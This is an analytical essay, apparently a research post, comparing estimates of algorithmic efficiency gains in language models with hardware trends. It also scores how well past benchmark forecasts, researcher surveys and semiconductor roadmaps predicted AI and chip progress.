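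Whether algorithms appear to improve at all can depend on what they are compared with. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers, modified to activate only part of the network for each word. The series becomes 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but it is always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers and so shows no progress relative to them.

Whether software has outpaced hardware also depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms may have improved only 20-fold at a tiny training budget of 10^16 FLOP, while ten years of Moore's law gives a 32-fold improvement in hardware. So a small university group and a leading company could have honestly reported very different rates of software progress.

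The weak point is Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation. They trained LSTMs with less than 10^17 FLOP and extended the results to more than 10^22, so a small error in the slope would become a large error in the total. They also acknowledge that LSTMs might do better at scale if tuned as carefully as transformers. I trust the figure of 352 less than their finding that the gain grows with scale.

### Better data

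Some of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress comes from better training text. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of it does. Developers once trained models on fairly raw web pages, but now they filter the pages heavily, pay experts to write examples and generate text with other models. Ho and colleagues couldn't distinguish better data from better use of the same data.

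In September 2026 Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author compared the gains from newer training methods and newer text in *pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took a public training method and a public collection of text from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on different combinations. Newer text reduced the computation needed 12-fold, while newer methods reduced it only 3.7-fold. Using both improved efficiency by 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in total, much less than the 44-fold that multiplying the two gains would give.

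The experiment's largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, so it would have missed most of the gains that appear only at scale. Careful filtering also probably helps small models more than large ones, which can absorb a lot of mediocre text. The experiment is good evidence that data matters, but weaker evidence about data's share of the gains in the largest models.

Some of these savings also leave out part of the computation. In distillation, developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. Epoch AI mentions DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and took 3% as much computation to train. Researchers usually count only the computation used to train the small model, although that model couldn't have existed without the large one.

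### Catching up with an existing model

The highest estimates measure how fast the training computation needed to match an existing model falls. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, studied models released from 2023 to 2025. For each of several scores on a composite of ten benchmarks, Scher identified the first model to reach that score and each later model that reached it with less training computation than any before. Scher then fitted a line through the models for each score and used its slope as the rate of progress. The median rate across scores was 16-fold a year, and an average that gave more weight to scores with better data was about 60-fold.

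Two inefficient models don't explain most of the result. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, which set some of the starting points, used a great deal of computation for what they could do, so later developers could match them with less just by being less wasteful. When Scher removed both models, the average fell only to 44-fold and the median hardly changed.

A more serious problem is that the individual slopes range from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year. Some of this spread comes from very short gaps between models. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training computation. Extending that saving over a year gives a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, but the saving reflects a difference between two companies.

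Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* and found large gaps in efficiency, even between models from the same company. After they adjusted for release date and developer, models near the top of the range were still 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom.

Catching up is also easier than leading. Followers know that the result is possible, can train on the leader's output and may aim at the same benchmarks. They can also use less computation in training and more when the model runs. Scher compares two Chinese models released seven and a half months apart. The later one did better with about a tenth of the training computation, but it reasons step by step, so its answers are much longer and it is more expensive to run. Scher forecast a 20-fold improvement over the next year, with an 80% interval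 from twofold to 200-fold.

### Estimates from 2026

Mertens and colleagues also estimated the progress that all developers shared. Matching a given score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning took 7.5 times less computation in late 2024 than in early 2023, or roughly 3.5 times less each year. On difficult mathematics problems, the reduction was 11-fold over the same period. But they attribute 80% to 90% of the performance of the best models to the amount of computation, which grew about 5,000-fold. That growth estimate is uncertain because OpenAI has never published the amount of computation used for GPT-4.5, the best model in the study.

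In Epoch AI's review, Anson Ho guesses that software now improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. His estimate is higher than most because it includes post-training, when developers later teach a model to follow instructions and reason. Early reasoning models did as well on some tests as ordinary models trained with ten times as much computation. The review also lists *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, whose main method gives sixfold a year, with results from twofold to 50-fold across model families.

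| Estimate | What it measures | Gain in efficiency per year |
|---|---|---|
| *pretraining progress is mostly data* | Small models, 2019–2025 | 1.6-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Largest budgets compared with LSTMs, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Prediction of the next word, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold |
| Mertens and colleagues | Shared progress on one test, 2023–2024 | 3.5-fold |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Many benchmarks combined | 6-fold |
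| Epoch AI | Personal best guess, including post-training | 10-fold |
| MIRI | Catching up with existing models, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

These estimates are less independent than they look. For example, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) takes its estimate of two- to sixfold a year from a single 2024 study, and the range nearly matches Ho and colleagues' confidence interval.

Estimates can also agree for different reasons. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares how efficiently models are trained with how efficiently they run. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, the price of reaching a fixed score on a set of graduate-level science questions has fallen about 3.2-fold a year for models with downloadable weights, close to Ho and colleagues' rate for training. But *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* attributes most of the gain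 in running costs to distillation. If so, the two rates have different causes and could easily diverge.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that hardware price-performance has grown about 1.5-fold a year over six decades, which is slightly slower than even the lowest estimate in the table. It is therefore hard to argue that software for language models has improved slowly, at least by the usual measures of efficiency. Total computation has grown about fourfold a year, faster than most of the estimates in the table, but mainly because companies have spent more.

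The range is wide enough to change whether a forecast counts as too optimistic or too pessimistic. A forecaster who predicted in 2019 that efficiency would double every year for five years would have expected a 32-fold gain. If efficiency grew 1.57-fold a year, the actual gain was less than tenfold, so E is −0.5 and the forecast was too optimistic. At threefold a year E is 0.9, and at tenfold it is 3.5, so the forecast was too pessimistic. Anyone who says that forecasters have underrated software progress, as critics of Ajeya Cotra's timeline model do, has to specify which measurement they mean.

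### Why hardware and software gains can't be fully separated

Effective compute is a meaningful measure only if better algorithms raise efficiency by about the same amount at every scale. If they help more at large scale, the usual way of estimating the gain gives the wrong answer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this method with how economists measure technology, which is to attribute to it any growth that labour and capital can't explain.

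The paper describes an extreme case in which capability equals T × A, where T is training computation and A is the quality of the algorithms, but can never exceed T². Better algorithms then help only until A reaches T, after which further improvements have no effect until developers buy more machines. Reality is probably less extreme, but the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM partly resembles this case.

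Researchers also need computation to discover better methods, because testing an idea on a small model may not show whether it will work on a large one. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". An idea that looks useless on a small model may also be valuable on a large one. For example, training a model to reason would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2 in 2019. Researchers didn't find the better balance between model size and amount of training text until 2022, partly because testing it required many expensive training runs.

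Some improvements let developers use more computation without reducing the amount needed. Large training runs can become unstable or run out of memory, and Patel thinks solving such problems was the main contribution of recent work on model design. An experiment that counts FLOP on small models measures almost none of the benefit of this work.

Software gains are hard to separate from hardware gains. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* describes a hypothetical company that uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed. When it buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck and the figure drops to 40%. Its programmers then get it back to 60%. They could reasonably claim a 1.5-fold improvement in software, but an outsider would see only that the company has more chips and uses them as well as before. Counting both the new chips and the programmers' improvement would count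 the same gain twice.

The essay also breaks down the fall in the cost of matching GPT-2. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training the model in 2019, and by early 2026 the programmer Andrej Karpathy could match it on one set of tests for $73. The essay offers only a plausible guess at the sources of this 600-fold saving: 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 8-fold from better data, 5-fold from better learning methods and 2.5-fold from fitting the program to the chips. Recent chips also suit transformers better than older ones, and it is unclear whether that counts as hardware or software progress.

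However, algorithmic progress doesn't depend entirely on more computing power. Bixby tested old and new programs on the same machines and still found huge gains. The best AI models also improved during 2025 without much growth in training computation, which suggests that better data and post-training can partly substitute for it.

Where efficiency depends on scale, forecasters will tend to err in the same direction on computation and efficiency, whereas under the folk claim they err in opposite directions. If companies buy more computation than a forecaster expected, measured efficiency will also grow faster than expected, and if they buy less, it will grow more slowly.

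## Forecasts of AI capabilities since 2016

If the reversal view is right, AI in the deep learning era should have gained most abilities sooner than forecasters expected. Scored forecasts from the first few years after 2012 are scarce, but there are many from 2016 onwards. Most are about benchmark scores or specific abilities, which depend on computing power as well as algorithms. A forecaster could therefore be too pessimistic about AI just by underestimating how many chips companies would buy.

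### The benchmark forecasts of 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. The forecasters worked through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. One of the benchmarks, MATH, which Steinhardt's research group had created, consists of problems from high-school mathematics contests. Another, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects, some at postgraduate level.

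*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares the first forecasts with the results. The best MATH score in 2021 was 6.9%. Forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. For MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the best model scored 68%. On both benchmarks, they gave scores this high a very low probability.

E doesn't suit percentage scores, because they can't grow past 100%, but the ratio of waiting times can still be used. The forecasters expected MATH scores to pass 50% by June 2025, nearly four years after the forecast. Scores passed 50% after about ten months, so the ratio of actual to expected waiting time was about 0.2.

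The miss on MATH looked bigger because of a coincidence in timing. Google announced the record result, from its language model Minerva, on the day of the deadline. Minerva had extra training on mathematical text. The previous record was about 7%, so the forecast would have been too high if the deadline had been one day earlier. That one day would barely change the ratio of waiting times, and by that measure the forecasters were far too pessimistic.

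Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution people could enter. Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, for a forecast without that limit. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that scores would be higher than 50.3% by 2026.

Machine learning researchers would probably have done worse. Steinhardt had thought the Hypermind forecasts for MATH were too optimistic, and he believed most of his colleagues expected even slower progress than he did. MATH's creators, quoted on the blog Planned Obsolescence, had found that accuracy was "increasing very slowly with model size" and thought bigger models alone wouldn't be enough.

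On the other two benchmarks, programs improved somewhat faster than expected at recognising actions in videos, but somewhat more slowly than expected at classifying images deliberately altered to cause errors.

### Forecasts made in 2022

In July 2022 Steinhardt made his own forecasts for June 2023, after a one-hour exercise with his research group that he describes in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*. These forecasts were much more accurate. The best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, meaning he had given a 41% chance to that score or a lower one. The MMLU result, 86.4%, was at his 66th percentile. Steinhardt (2023) judged in *AI forecasting two years in* that the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, had done slightly better than he had. Hypermind's forecasters again predicted far too low a score on MMLU.

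Two results are too few to show that a forecaster is well calibrated, but Steinhardt had also published his reasoning. He expected larger models to produce most of the improvement on MMLU, and they did, with OpenAI's GPT-4. Anyone who missed that improvement may therefore have underestimated computation more than algorithms. On MATH, he identified most of the sources of progress but forgot that larger models would also train on more data.

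The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held the same year, brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
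| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. But all four results depend on language models, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four independent ones. Hardware may explain part of the surprise, since participants also expected the largest training runs to stay fairly cheap.

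Some of the experts' advantage may have come from following the news. Google had announced its Minerva model shortly before many of the first-round forecasts were due, and experts were more likely than superforecasters to have heard about it. In that round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score was 55%, barely above what Minerva had already achieved.

The participants were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million, which gives an E of −1.5 for the superforecasters and −1.8 for the experts. The superforecasters also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

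This is close to a direct test of the folk claim, because the same people forecast software and physical technology over similar periods. Their errors were the opposite of what the claim predicts. But carbon removal isn't computing hardware, and its growth depends heavily on subsidies and investment.

The Forecasting Research Institute scored forecasts on 38 questions, including those on AI. Individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended the current trend, and the group median didn't clearly beat it. This gives some support to the view that forecasters' errors depend on the type of forecast, though the rule did well partly because many of the quantities being forecast changed slowly.

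### The Metaculus tournament

Errors were less one-sided across a larger set of questions. Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 forecasting questions about AI from Metaculus in 2019, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked where each result fell in the crowd's probability distribution. If forecasts are unbiased, results should be spread evenly across the percentiles, and Prieto found no significant departure from an even spread.

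The overall balance came from errors in opposite directions.

| Type of question | Example | Crowd's error |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best score on a machine learning test | Too pessimistic |
| Computation | Best GPU performance per dollar | Too optimistic |
| Publications | Number of new papers in a research area | Too optimistic |
| Economic indicators | Stock market value of technology companies | Slightly too optimistic, possibly by chance |

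Steinhardt asked mainly about benchmarks, so his results don't conflict with Prieto's. The Metaculus crowd overestimated hardware progress and underestimated software progress, which fits the reversal view and is the opposite of the folk claim.

The hardware half of this result is weaker. Some of the computation questions were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with AI. AI chips' performance per dollar also rose much faster from mid-2024, after Prieto's analysis, so the 42 questions he couldn't include might change the result.

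Although the crowd's forecasts showed no overall bias, they only narrowly beat chance. When the crowd was too optimistic, it was usually far too optimistic, with more results below its 10th percentile than between its 10th and 50th.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The people in these tournaments chose to make forecasts, while surveys also reach researchers who wouldn't otherwise publish any. In 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had presented work at two leading machine learning conferences (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). They asked the researchers when each of 32 milestones would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could achieve it within a year if it chose to. Graders can only see what laboratories have published, so they will tend to date milestones later than they became feasible, making the researchers look more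 optimistic than they were.

Levermore (2023) estimated that the researchers expected AI to reach about nine of the milestones by February 2023, and judged that it had reached ten. Levermore also found that multiplying or dividing every predicted wait by 1.5 made the forecasts less accurate. Alexander graded the same list in *Through a Glass Darkly* and counted six milestones that came earlier than the median forecast and six that came later.

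This is evidence against a general bias in the 2016 forecasts, but the errors were again in opposite directions for different kinds of milestones. Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than expected in writing text and code, and slower than expected in games and robotics. For example, the median forecast in 2016 for a robot that folds laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker was 5.6 years, but no robot had done it by 2023.

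Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. In 2023 Alexander found that nine milestones had come earlier than the new median forecasts and none had come later. The earliest median was 2024, so no milestone could have come later than forecast by then, which makes this result weaker evidence of pessimism than it seems. Six of the medians fall before 2027. AI had already reached four of those milestones when Alexander wrote, and the other two were winning at the video games StarCraft and Angry Birds.

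The researchers also estimated the year by which each milestone had a 10% chance of being reached, which gives a fairer test. If those estimates were accurate, only about three of the 32 milestones should ever be reached before that year, but eight had been within about a year of the survey. AI had reached three milestones before the survey began, including a 2019 win at poker that the researchers expected in 2027. Even without those three, at least five were reached before their 10% year. ChatGPT alone reached five milestones that the median forecasts had put four to ten years away.

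Alexander suspects that the researchers did much worse in 2022 than in 2016 because many people give a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever the current date. Between the two surveys, the typical forecast date moved three years later, although six years had passed. On this account, the 2016 forecasts were accurate partly by luck, since someone who always says "about six years" will be right if asked six years before the event but far off if asked a month before it.

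Question wording also had a large effect. The surveys asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when they would be able to do the same for every occupation. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, but *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports very different dates for a 50% chance of each.

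| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Forecasts differed by 69 to 104 years depending on whether the question was worded in terms of tasks or occupations. They changed less between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, by 13 years for tasks and 48 years for occupations.

In 2023, researchers who were asked for the year in which there was an even chance of AI being able to do every task gave an answer equivalent to 17 years. Others were asked the same question in a different form, as the chance by particular years, and their answers implied 34 years. Because the form of the question had such a large effect, a difference of a few years between a forecast and the outcome is weak evidence of what researchers believed.

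Answers were no more consistent when the same people were asked again. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that people surveyed in both 2016 and 2019 moved their forecast for when AI could do every task from 2062 to 2076. Yet researchers surveyed in 2019 expected many individual milestones sooner than those surveyed in 2016 had.

In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues also asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade with only half as much of a given input. Respondents thought that a smaller fall in computing costs would have slowed it most, and that less progress in algorithms and less effort by researchers would have slowed it least. They may have underrated software, but they could also be right, since the computation used to train language models grew faster than algorithmic efficiency did by most estimates.

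### Open problems in mathematics

Researchers were especially pessimistic about mathematics. In 2016 they expected AI to take 34 years to match the best students in the Putnam competition, a very hard contest for undergraduates. They expected it to take 43 years to routinely choose and prove theorems good enough for top journals.

The 2023 survey added a harder milestone: solving a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without further human input. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium Prize problems and offered $1 million for solving each one. Researchers expected AI to reach the milestone in 27 years, by 2050.

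It took about three years for AI to help solve a Millennium Prize problem. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, about how prime numbers are distributed, had been open since 1859. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several checking programs.

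| Milestone | Survey | Median forecast | Outcome used | Ratio of actual to predicted wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best Putnam students | 2016 | 2050 | By November 2026 | At most 0.3 |
| Match the best Putnam students | 2022 | 2027 | By November 2026 | At most 0.9 |
| Solve a long-standing open problem | 2023 | 2050 | November 2026, with human guidance | 0.1 |

The Putnam date is only an upper limit, assuming that a model able to help prove the Riemann hypothesis can also solve undergraduate contest problems. Researchers' forecasts in the 2022 survey were much closer than those in the 2016 survey, so the pessimism about mathematics wasn't constant.

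The Riemann proof doesn't strictly meet the survey's definition. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. But the direction of the error would be the same even if AI couldn't solve such a problem alone until late 2031, because the ratio would be only 0.3.

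The theorem-proving milestone is harder to date. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, whose timeline model had underestimated algorithmic efficiency, predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the middle of the year she had decided that this prediction had failed, but she then found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed (*Hurtling through 2026*, Planned Obsolescence, 2026). The researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to prove publishable theorems in 22 years, so they will have been far too pessimistic if it happens in the next few years.

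Researchers also misjudged the order in which AI would gain capabilities. In 2023 they expected a machine to be able to install the wiring in a new house in 17 years, and AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics ten years after that. AI has already solved such a problem, but no robot can yet wire a house. The RAND panel's list also put developments in the wrong order.

Mathematics is strong evidence for the reversal view, but it may be an extreme case. A computer can check a proof, which helps developers train models and lets everyone see when a model has succeeded, and few other kinds of work have both advantages.

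### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

More recent benchmark forecasts have been fairly accurate, at least among people who follow AI closely. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) describes a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, on what would happen in 2025. The 421 respondents answered between the end of November 2024 and January 20, 2025. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they were far more optimistic about AI progress than the researchers in Grace's surveys.

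Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results for five benchmarks. A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches a baseline set by human experts.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Starting score | Median forecast | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research tasks | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing problems in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
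| Cybench | Cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was somewhat too high. Some respondents had an advantage because OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open. o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, so people who answered afterwards had much less progress left to predict.

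The largest error was on Cybench, partly because some respondents thought developers would avoid publishing high scores that might draw attention to the risk of cyberattacks. Their forecasts could be too low even if they were right about what the models can do.

People who expected human-level AI by 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores, but their forecasts weren't more accurate than other people's. Respondents who expected it later were slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be chance.

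Not all recent forecasts were too low. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and improve very quickly. The group graded the scenario in early 2026 and found that measured progress in 2025 had been about two-thirds as fast as in the scenario. This error is in the direction of the folk claim, but the scenario wasn't its authors' median forecast. Eli Lifland, a co-author, has put his median date for human-level AI at around 2031.

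Cotra's forecasts for 2026, by contrast, underestimated progress. In January she predicted the length of software tasks that AI would be able to complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a person. By early March her forecast already looked clearly too low.

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a panel of experts repeatedly, which should eventually show whether their forecasts are improving. In the fifth round, published in February 2026, the institute asked superforecasters when AI would beat them on a forecasting benchmark. Good Judgment objects in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the institute's summary made their answers sound more bullish than the full report did. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer.

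### Economic use

A model can score well on a benchmark without being very useful at work. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Epoch AI, thinks models are becoming more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. If so, forecasts of economic use could be too high while forecasts of test scores are too low.

The clearest recent counterexample is the AI Digest survey, whose respondents expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025. It reached $30.4 billion, so E is about 0.3. The survey had given them a partly outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure was about $6.4 billion. But even someone who knew the true figure and expected revenue to triple would have predicted only $19.2 billion.

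Revenue is an imperfect measure of usefulness, because companies may pay for AI that they are only trying out. The survey's other result on AI's wider effects, which was about public opinion, is weaker evidence, since people can use a technology heavily without worrying about it. Respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did.

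Some evidence suggests that forecasters are too optimistic about events outside the laboratory. The Metaculus crowd slightly overestimated economic indicators, though not significantly in statistical terms. The hit rate for the State of AI Report's predictions, many of them about deals and products, has fallen to 48% after ten more were graded. When a prediction that something will happen within a year fails, it was usually too early. Company forecasts for self-driving cars are much stronger evidence of optimism, but the cars' delays also involved safety, regulation and hardware.

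Doubts about whether employers would adopt automation may also help explain why researchers expect automating every occupation to take so long. Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider only whether automation was feasible, but suggest that some may have counted an occupation as automated only once employers had adopted the technology. The 2016 survey's forecasts can soon be tested more directly, because respondents expected AI to outperform people at driving trucks by 2027 and at retail work by 2031.

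## Why forecasts of hardware and software might err differently

Most hardware forecasts in the record predicted trends, while most software forecasts predicted milestones, so it is hard to tell whether the subject or the type of forecast caused the errors. The table gives two cases of each combination of subject and type.

| | Hardware | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Trend | Chip density, 1994 roadmap: too pessimistic (E = 0.3) | Algorithmic efficiency, Ajeya Cotra, 2020: too pessimistic (E = 0.4 per year) |
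| Trend | Clock speed, 2001 roadmap: too optimistic (E = −0.5) | Best MATH score, Hypermind, 2021: too pessimistic (12.7% forecast, 50.3% actual) |
| Milestone | Fusion power, RAND panel, 1964: too optimistic (ratio at least 2.8) | Translation with correct grammar, RAND panel, 1964: too optimistic (ratio 3.5–5.2) |
| Milestone | Three-dimensional chips in common use, Ray Kurzweil, 1999: too optimistic (ratio 1.9) | Long-standing mathematics problem, survey of researchers, 2023: too pessimistic (ratio 0.1) |

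The folk claim gets the direction of error right in only two of the eight cases, chip density and translation. The forecast-type view, which expects modest trend errors in both directions and large milestone errors, fits all but the two software trends. The reversal view barely addresses hardware, but it fits all four software cases, because the only software forecast that was too optimistic dates from 1964. So the type of forecast accounts fairly well for the hardware errors, while the software errors seem to depend more on the forecast's date.

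These cases aren't a random sample, and choosing others would change the count. The RAND panel's forecast of a Moon landing was almost exactly right, so including it would make forecasts of hardware milestones look better. The *AI 2027* scenario was too optimistic about 2025, so including it would make the errors in forecasts of software trends look less one-sided. Both software trends also date from the 2020s, so they can't show whether earlier forecasters would have made the same mistake.

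The size of Cotra's error is also uncertain. It was 0.36 per year if efficiency tripled every year, but 0.08 if efficiency grew 1.57-fold a year, the lowest of the recent estimates. The two hardware trend errors were each about 0.05 per year.

Some forecasts are partly trends and partly milestones. For example, experts at the TechCast project predict when 30% of the market in industrialised countries will have adopted a technology. Kott and Perconti cite a review by William Halal, which found that over ten years these forecasts were typically wrong by one to three years. That is very good for milestones, and the numerical definition may well have helped. However, Halal was reviewing a project he runs, and experts also judged the outcomes.

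### Compound growth

Hardware forecasts might be too low because people are bad at estimating compound growth. In a 1963 article that Muehlhauser quotes, Claude Shannon suggested that people extend the past in a straight line while technology tends to grow exponentially, so their predictions are usually "far too conservative".

Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, describe a simple model of this mistake by the economists Matthew Levy and Joshua Tasoff:

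believed growth = α(1 + r)^t + (1 − α)(1 + rt)

Here r is the true growth rate, t is the number of years and α is the share of the growth that a person compounds correctly. At 60% a year, a quantity grows 110-fold in ten years. Someone with an α of zero adds 60% of the starting amount each year and expects only sevenfold growth, so E is 1.2. At 10% a year, the same mistake gives an E of only 0.1. The bias should therefore distort forecasts of computing much more than forecasts of technologies that improve more slowly.

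Psychologists have studied exponential growth bias since 1975, when William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people five years of a pollution index that rose from 3 to 148 and asked them to predict its value five years later. The researchers put the correct answer at 25,000. In some versions, two-thirds of the answers were less than a tenth of that. Teichman and Zamir (2022), in *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law*, mention a recent criticism that the numbers didn't follow an exact exponential curve. Pollution also needn't grow exponentially, so some of the low guesses may have been reasonable. But Teichman and Zamir point out that many later experiments found the same bias.

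Quick feedback improves predictions much more than training, prizes or calculators do. Advanced students of economics and business did better than other students but still guessed too low. In one study, raising the top prize for accuracy from $15 to $75 made no difference, and in another, people with calculators or pencil and paper did no better than people without them. But people who made 100 predictions, one step ahead each time, and saw the right answer after each one were very accurate. Engineers who see a new generation of chips every two or three years get some feedback, but far less than those people did.

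The way a growth rate is worded also affects how well people extrapolate it. Schonger and Sele asked 227 Swiss university students how far a disease would spread in 30 days from 974 cases. They told one group that cases grew by 26% a day and the other that cases doubled every three days, which is nearly the same rate. The correct answer was about a million. The median guess was 15,000 in the first group (E = 1.8) and 256,000 in the second (E = 0.6). When growth was slower, the group given the doubling time had almost no error. People usually state Moore's law as a doubling time, so it should be one of the easier trends to grasp.

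Straight-line thinking might also help to explain Amara's law. In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked people to estimate the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). The average estimates rose in nearly a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, which is the pattern Amara's law describes.

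But professional forecasters can calculate compound growth. Gordon Bell and Jim Gray knew the existing trend in 1997 and deliberately forecast much slower growth. Such caution may have social causes. Ajay Gambhir, an energy researcher quoted in Quartz, says that experts risk "getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in costs over ten years. That is only about 15% a year, while the cost of a transistor fell by an average of 39% a year for decades.

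Low forecasts can also come from methods that involve no intuition. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested how well experts and statistical models predicted what energy technologies would cost in 2019. The models did better, but both underestimated progress in almost every technology. The researchers warn in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that they studied related technologies over a single period, so the underestimates could all reflect the same surprise. J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond's extrapolations, which covered a wider range of technologies, had no significant bias up to 11 years ahead.

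The most serious problem with this explanation is that algorithmic efficiency also compounds, and by most recent estimates it has grown faster than chip price-performance. If people underrate compound growth, they should underrate both. The bias could therefore explain why Cotra's figure was too low, but not why forecasters would expect too much of software.

### Published trends and roadmaps

Hardware forecasters could look up a trend, and many of the people who read it were trying to make it come true. Spencer and Seidel report in *International Technology Roadmaps* that the organisers of the American semiconductor industry's 1994 roadmap assumed complexity would keep rising fourfold every three years until 2010. Many experts doubted this, but nobody could agree on how progress would slow down, so the organisers kept the trend. Companies then used the roadmap to plan research and investment.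 Gordon Moore later said that his law "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress", according to van Gerven's *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*.

Competition helped to keep companies on schedule. Mollick describes how American companies were late with 64-kilobit memory chips because they were trying out methods meant for the next generation. Japanese companies improved their existing designs, reached the market almost two years sooner and came to dominate the 64-kilobit generation. In earlier years, a delay like this might only have slowed the whole industry, but after that, falling behind the usual pace was very risky.

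However, a forecast that companies work towards should turn out accurate rather than too low. The error in the folk claim arises only when companies overshoot the target, and they did so only for some targets. The 1994 roadmap predicted lines 0.18 microns wide in 2001 and 0.13 microns wide in 2004. Manufacturers reached those widths in 1999 and 2001, so the ratio of actual to predicted wait was about 0.7 for both. The same roadmap predicted 64-gigabit memory chips by 2010, but the largest on sale that year held 4 gigabits, which gives an E of −1.2. One reason is that the industry had planned for physically larger chips. The 1992 edition predicted that the area of a memory chip would grow more than sevenfold by 2007, but large chips are expensive to make, so manufacturers kept them small. A roadmap seems most effective when meeting its targets also saves money.

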